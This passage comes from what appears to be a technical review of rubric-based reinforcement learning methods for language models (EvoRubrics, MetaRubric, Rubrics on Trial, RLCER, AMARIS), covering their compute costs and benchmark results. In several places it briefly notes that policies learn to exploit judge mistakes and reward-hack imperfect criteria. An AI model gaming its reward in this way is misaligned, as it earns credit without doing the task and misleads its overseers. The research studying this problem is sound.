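Ding and colleagues allow OnlineRubrics one call to the writer per prompt, so it needs 25 per cent more calls than fixed rubrics. Training took 26 per cent longer. The original method makes a separate call for each pair. With four pairs and one call to merge duplicates, it would make five calls per prompt, bringing the total to 72 with the judging. It also has to generate the control responses.

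In EvoRubrics, the policy and the rubric writer share one base model and differ only in added weights, which make up about 0.5 per cent of the total. At each step, the policy writes four answers to a prompt and the writer produces four rubrics. The judge marks every answer with every rubric, and the policy's reward is the average mark. The writer's reward depends equally on how well its rubrics spread the answers' scores, cover different qualities, resemble the physicians' rubric for the prompt, and, when shown to the policy, help it improve its answers.

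An EvoRubrics step covers only half as many prompts as a step with fixed rubrics, so the difference per prompt is larger than the difference per step shown in the table. Per prompt, EvoRubrics takes 20 calls instead of 4 and about 3.6 times as long. Its 80 calls per step consist of 64 to mark 16 answers with four rubrics each and 16 to compare 16 rubrics with the physicians' versions. The true number may be higher, because the judge would also have to mark 64 revised answers to reward rubrics that help the policy improve.

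On HealthBench's hardest cases, a Qwen3-8B policy earned 42.3 per cent of the available points after training with EvoRubrics, 38.3 per cent with the physicians' fixed rubrics and 37.7 per cent with OnlineRubrics. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 36.6, 27.8 and 8.0 per cent. The smaller policy had scored 22.5 per cent before training, far more than it did after training with OnlineRubrics. Ding and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so that drop may not be typical.

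Training the writer accounts for only part of the gain over fixed rubrics. A version that used the writer without training it also beat the physicians' fixed rubrics, though by less. Averaging over four rubrics may explain some of that smaller gain. When Ding and colleagues removed the physicians' rubrics from the writer's reward, the 4B policy still scored 34.0 per cent on HealthBench. But on Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, it scored only 41.7 per cent, compared with 56.0 per cent before training. The physicians' rubrics therefore seem to keep the writer's criteria useful beyond the training data.

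*EvoRubric* (2026), a separate project with nearly the same name, addresses the related danger that a criterion can separate responses well but require something the question gives no reason to want. A frozen copy of the initial policy checks whether new criteria are valid, and the rubric writer is rewarded for rubrics that rank the responses much as other rubrics do. The method also removes criteria that all responses meet.

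### Rewording criteria between stages

MetaRubric, published in October 2026, targets a form of false credit in which the judge gives credit for something the response leaves out completely. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after getting a stent, and the rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The judge still gives credit to a response that only says guidelines differ between regions.

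Fan and Yoon measured this by having GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to meet the criterion from 1,000 responses that had earned credit. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0 per cent of the edited responses, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8 per cent. When GPT-5.5 deleted only general statements, GPT-4o-mini still credited 93.1 per cent and GPT-5.4-mini 95.0 per cent.

Vague wording can cause such mistakes. The criterion "considers the patient's location" is easier to satisfy by accident than "asks for the patient's location". After each stage of training, the writer receives some of the policy's responses and may reword an unclear criterion, but must not change what the original rubric required. The new wording must bring the judge's verdicts closer to reference verdicts by more than 0.02 on average across 20 held-out cases, and it must pass a separate check that the meaning is the same.

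If each case provides one verdict, a net gain of one case is an improvement of 0.05, so luck can be enough to pass. GPT-5.4-mini acts as the judge, writes and reviews the criteria, and supplies the reference verdicts, so a mistake it makes in all these roles could go undetected.

Fan and Yoon also change the weights between stages. They sort the criteria into groups by importance and a few other features, and update each group as follows:

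τ ← τ + 0.1 × (group's failure rate − average failure rate)

weight = base weight × e^τ

If the policy fails a group of criteria 70 per cent of the time and the average failure rate is 40 per cent, the group's weight rises by about 3 per cent. No weight may rise more than 20 per cent above its base value, and a minor criterion can't outweigh a more important one of the same kind.

The rubrics changed a great deal during training. The policy in these runs was Qwen3-4B, or its vision version for the dental images.

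| Training data | Criteria | Changed at least once | Average words before | Average words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10,448 | 45.2% | 40.8 | 46.3 |
| PubMedQA (medical research questions) | 2,949 | 29.8% | 14.3 | 18.2 |
| MMOral-RL (dental images) | 8,672 | 60.6% | 16.9 | 22.5 |

These percentages exclude weight changes but include changes to labels that link a criterion to an altered version of the same prompt, so not every change counted is a rewording.

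Testing this many revisions could take more model calls than judging the rollouts. On HealthBench, 4,727 criteria changed. If each change took one call to propose, one to review and 20 to test, that would be about 104,000 calls, not counting rejected proposals. At 144 rollouts per step and one judge call per rollout, that many calls would judge the rollouts from about 720 steps. The published settings allow at most one proposal between stages, which is hard to reconcile with thousands of changed criteria unless the limit applies to each prompt separately.

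### Using the final rubric from the start

If revision helps only by producing a better rubric, a developer could revise once and reuse that rubric for every later run. Fan and Yoon tested this by training a new policy with MetaRubric's final rubric, kept fixed throughout. The table compares the result with their other runs. The figures for MetaRubric without revisions are calculated from the score drops they report.

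| Training | HealthBench-Hard, accuracy | MMOral-OPG, dental images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| Ordinary GRPO, fixed rubric | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| MetaRubric, initial rubric throughout | 9.85 | 21.95 |
| Final rubric throughout | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| MetaRubric with revisions | 13.02 | 26.35 |

When kept fixed throughout training, the final rubric recovered only 5.0 per cent of MetaRubric's gain on HealthBench-Hard and 20.7 per cent on the dental images. Fan and Yoon conclude that the sequence of revisions matters, because requirements that suit a policy late in training may teach it less at the beginning. The result fits that explanation, but the final rubric did no better than the initial one, which was also kept fixed. Both did worse than ordinary GRPO, which suggests that something else in the set-up held these runs back or that results vary widely between runs. Each result comes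 from a single run.

The size of MetaRubric's advantage is also uncertain. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, scored 13.28 on HealthBench-Hard and 25.72 on the dental images without rubric revision. On these two tests, changing the training algorithm helped about as much as using the full MetaRubric.

### Testing criteria before training

Rubrics on Trial builds the rubric before the policy's first update. Starting from an empty rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposes a criterion for a prompt. It then writes a response that meets the criterion and makes the smallest edit that causes the response to fail it. If the edited response is no worse than the original, the method rejects the criterion.

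This comparison can favour an unnecessary criterion, because removing the text that meets it may damage the response in other ways. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the criterion requires the response to check the options in two separate steps. Deleting both steps leaves an answer with no explanation, which looks worse. The model therefore also writes the best response it can that doesn't meet the criterion, perhaps one that explains in a single step that only 29 isn't divisible by 3. It then edits this response to meet the criterion. The criterion is added to the rubric only if meeting it improves the response in both comparisons.

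Yang and colleagues tested whether comparing responses works better than comparing rubrics. They added a plausible but harmful criterion to HealthBench rubrics and asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash which version was better. It chose correctly 40 per cent of the time when it compared the text of the rubrics and 91 per cent when it compared responses written to satisfy them.

They also prove that such comparisons predict which rubric would train the better policy under idealised training, where the policy meets the rubric completely and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original policy. Real policies also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so a criterion can pass the test and still lead to reward hacking.

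On nine sets of response pairs, the tested rubrics led to the right choice 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 71.1 per cent for rubrics written in one attempt. Policies trained with the tested rubrics also improved. Qwen2.5-7B scored 53.4 on the style-adjusted Arena-Hard benchmark before training, 55.2 after training with one-attempt rubrics and 57.9 after training with tested ones.

The process runs for up to ten rounds per prompt. Adding a criterion takes at least seven calls: one to propose it, four to write and edit the responses, and two to compare them. Ten rounds take at least 70 calls, plus the checks that each response meets or breaks the right criteria. In later rounds, accuracy hardly rose but the number of calls and criteria kept growing, and each extra criterion adds to the judge's work during training. A developer can therefore stop early and lose little accuracy. But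 since the rubric stays fixed once training starts, it will still become less useful as the policy improves.

### Criteria from the policy itself

Having the policy write the rubric takes the least compute, because it needs no strong model. Sheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*. Their method, RLCER, rewards good reasoning in mathematics. The policy solves a problem several times, then reads its own reasoning and proposes criteria for it, such as avoiding detours. A separate frozen model checks which solutions meet each criterion.

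In RLCER, a criterion is valid only if some solutions meet it and others don't, and if meeting it has a correlation above 0.2 with getting the right answer. The policy is rewarded for correct answers and for reasoning that meets the valid criteria. It also writes the criteria, and its reward for writing them is the share that are valid, which encourages it to replace criteria that every solution meets. RLCER did better than training that rewarded only correct answers.

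The correlation test is weak in small groups. Suppose four of eight solutions are correct and an irrelevant criterion applies to four of the eight at random. The correlation exceeds 0.2 if at least three of those four are correct, which happens 24 per cent of the time.

RLCER also doesn't reduce the amount of judging. If each of eight solutions leads to five proposed criteria, checking all 40 criteria on all eight solutions takes 320 verdicts per problem. RLCER needs problems with known answers, so it can't replace a strong rubric writer for tasks such as medical advice.

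### How often to revise

Revising the rubric often limits how long the policy is rewarded for a new fault. A rubric writer that recognises the fault could add a criterion against it soon after it appears if revisions come every 10 steps, but if they come every 200, the fault could first spread to most of the policy's responses.

When the rubric is revised often, each change is also based on fewer rollouts, so the rubric writer may react to a chance pattern and reverse the change a few steps later. *AMARIS* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces such reversals by giving the writer a searchable record of earlier rollouts, revisions and their results. The writer can then check whether a fault has appeared before and whether an earlier fix failed.

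Revising the rubric also takes many model calls. AMARIS processes 256 prompts per step, with four rollouts each, and calls GPT-OSS-120B twice for each of the 1,024 rollouts, once to score it and once to diagnose its faults. When all prompts share one rubric, summarising the diagnoses and revising the rubric takes only about 35 calls to GPT-5.1. Most of the extra calls therefore go to GPT-OSS-120B rather than the stronger GPT-5.1. The revision runs in the background, and training waits only if the rubric would otherwise be more than one version old.

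When each prompt has its own rubric, the size of the dataset limits how often a rubric can change. AMARIS draws 102,400 prompts in 400 steps from a set of about 20,000 medical prompts, so each prompt comes up about five times and its rubric can change only a few times. A shared rubric can change at every step and did almost as well, scoring 35.6 on HealthBench compared with 36.0 for separate rubrics. The best method with fixed rubrics scored 33.0.

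New criteria can also make a trained judge outdated, because a probe or small model trained on verdicts under the old criteria may be less accurate on the new ones. A developer who revises the rubric often may do better with a general-purpose judge than with one that needs new labels after each revision.

### Comparing scores after a revision

Suppose a policy earns 8 of 10 possible points on average. A revision removes a criterion worth 4 points that every rollout meets and adds one worth 4 points that only a quarter of rollouts meet. The average reward falls from 0.8 to 0.5, although the policy hasn't changed. GRPO can handle this drop, but a developer who uses average reward to choose the best version of the policy or decide when to stop training could draw the wrong conclusion.

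The developer can measure the effect of a revision by having the judge rescore a fixed set of responses with the new rubric. The responses haven't changed, so any change in their average score comes from the rubric or from random variation in the judge. If their average falls from 0.70 to 0.45 while the policy's reward falls from 0.80 to 0.60, the policy has probably improved slightly.

This correction is approximate, because revisions often target the policy's latest faults, which older responses may not have. The fixed set should therefore include responses from several stages of training, and the developer can add recent ones, scoring them with both the old and the new rubric. Pairs that experts have already ranked are especially useful. If a revision reverses the experts' ranking, the developer should inspect the revision before using it.

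Marking the set again takes relatively few verdicts if revisions are infrequent. In the earlier example of a run with 1,000 steps and 5.12 million verdicts, changing the rubric every 50 steps would mean 19 revisions before the run ends. A fixed set of 200 responses with ten criteria each takes 2,000 verdicts to mark, so marking it once at the start and again after each revision takes 40,000 verdicts, or 0.8 per cent of the training verdicts. If each revision changes only three of the ten criteria, the judge needs to mark only those three again, and the total falls to 13,400.

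If the rubric changed at every step, marking the whole set each time would take 2 million verdicts, or 39 per cent of the training total. A developer could instead mark it every 50 steps and measure the combined effect of the changes since the last check. Using a strong reference judge that costs 20 times as much per verdict, this would add about 16 per cent to the cost of judging.

### The missing comparison at equal compute

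None of these studies clearly shows how often to revise, or how strong the writer should be, for a given amount of compute. Wu and colleagues come closest. They varied the interval between revisions from one to eight steps, and scores differed by at most 1.3 points. They also tried different models as the writer. But more frequent revision presumably took more model calls, so the runs weren't compared at equal compute.

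If AMARIS diagnosed rollouts only on the steps when it revised the rubric, revising every eight steps would cut the average number of GPT-OSS-120B calls per step from 2,048 to 1,152. The 896 calls saved would be enough to judge seven-eighths of the rollouts a second time. A fair test would use those calls for repeated judgements, a stronger judge or more training steps in the run with fewer revisions, and then compare the policies.
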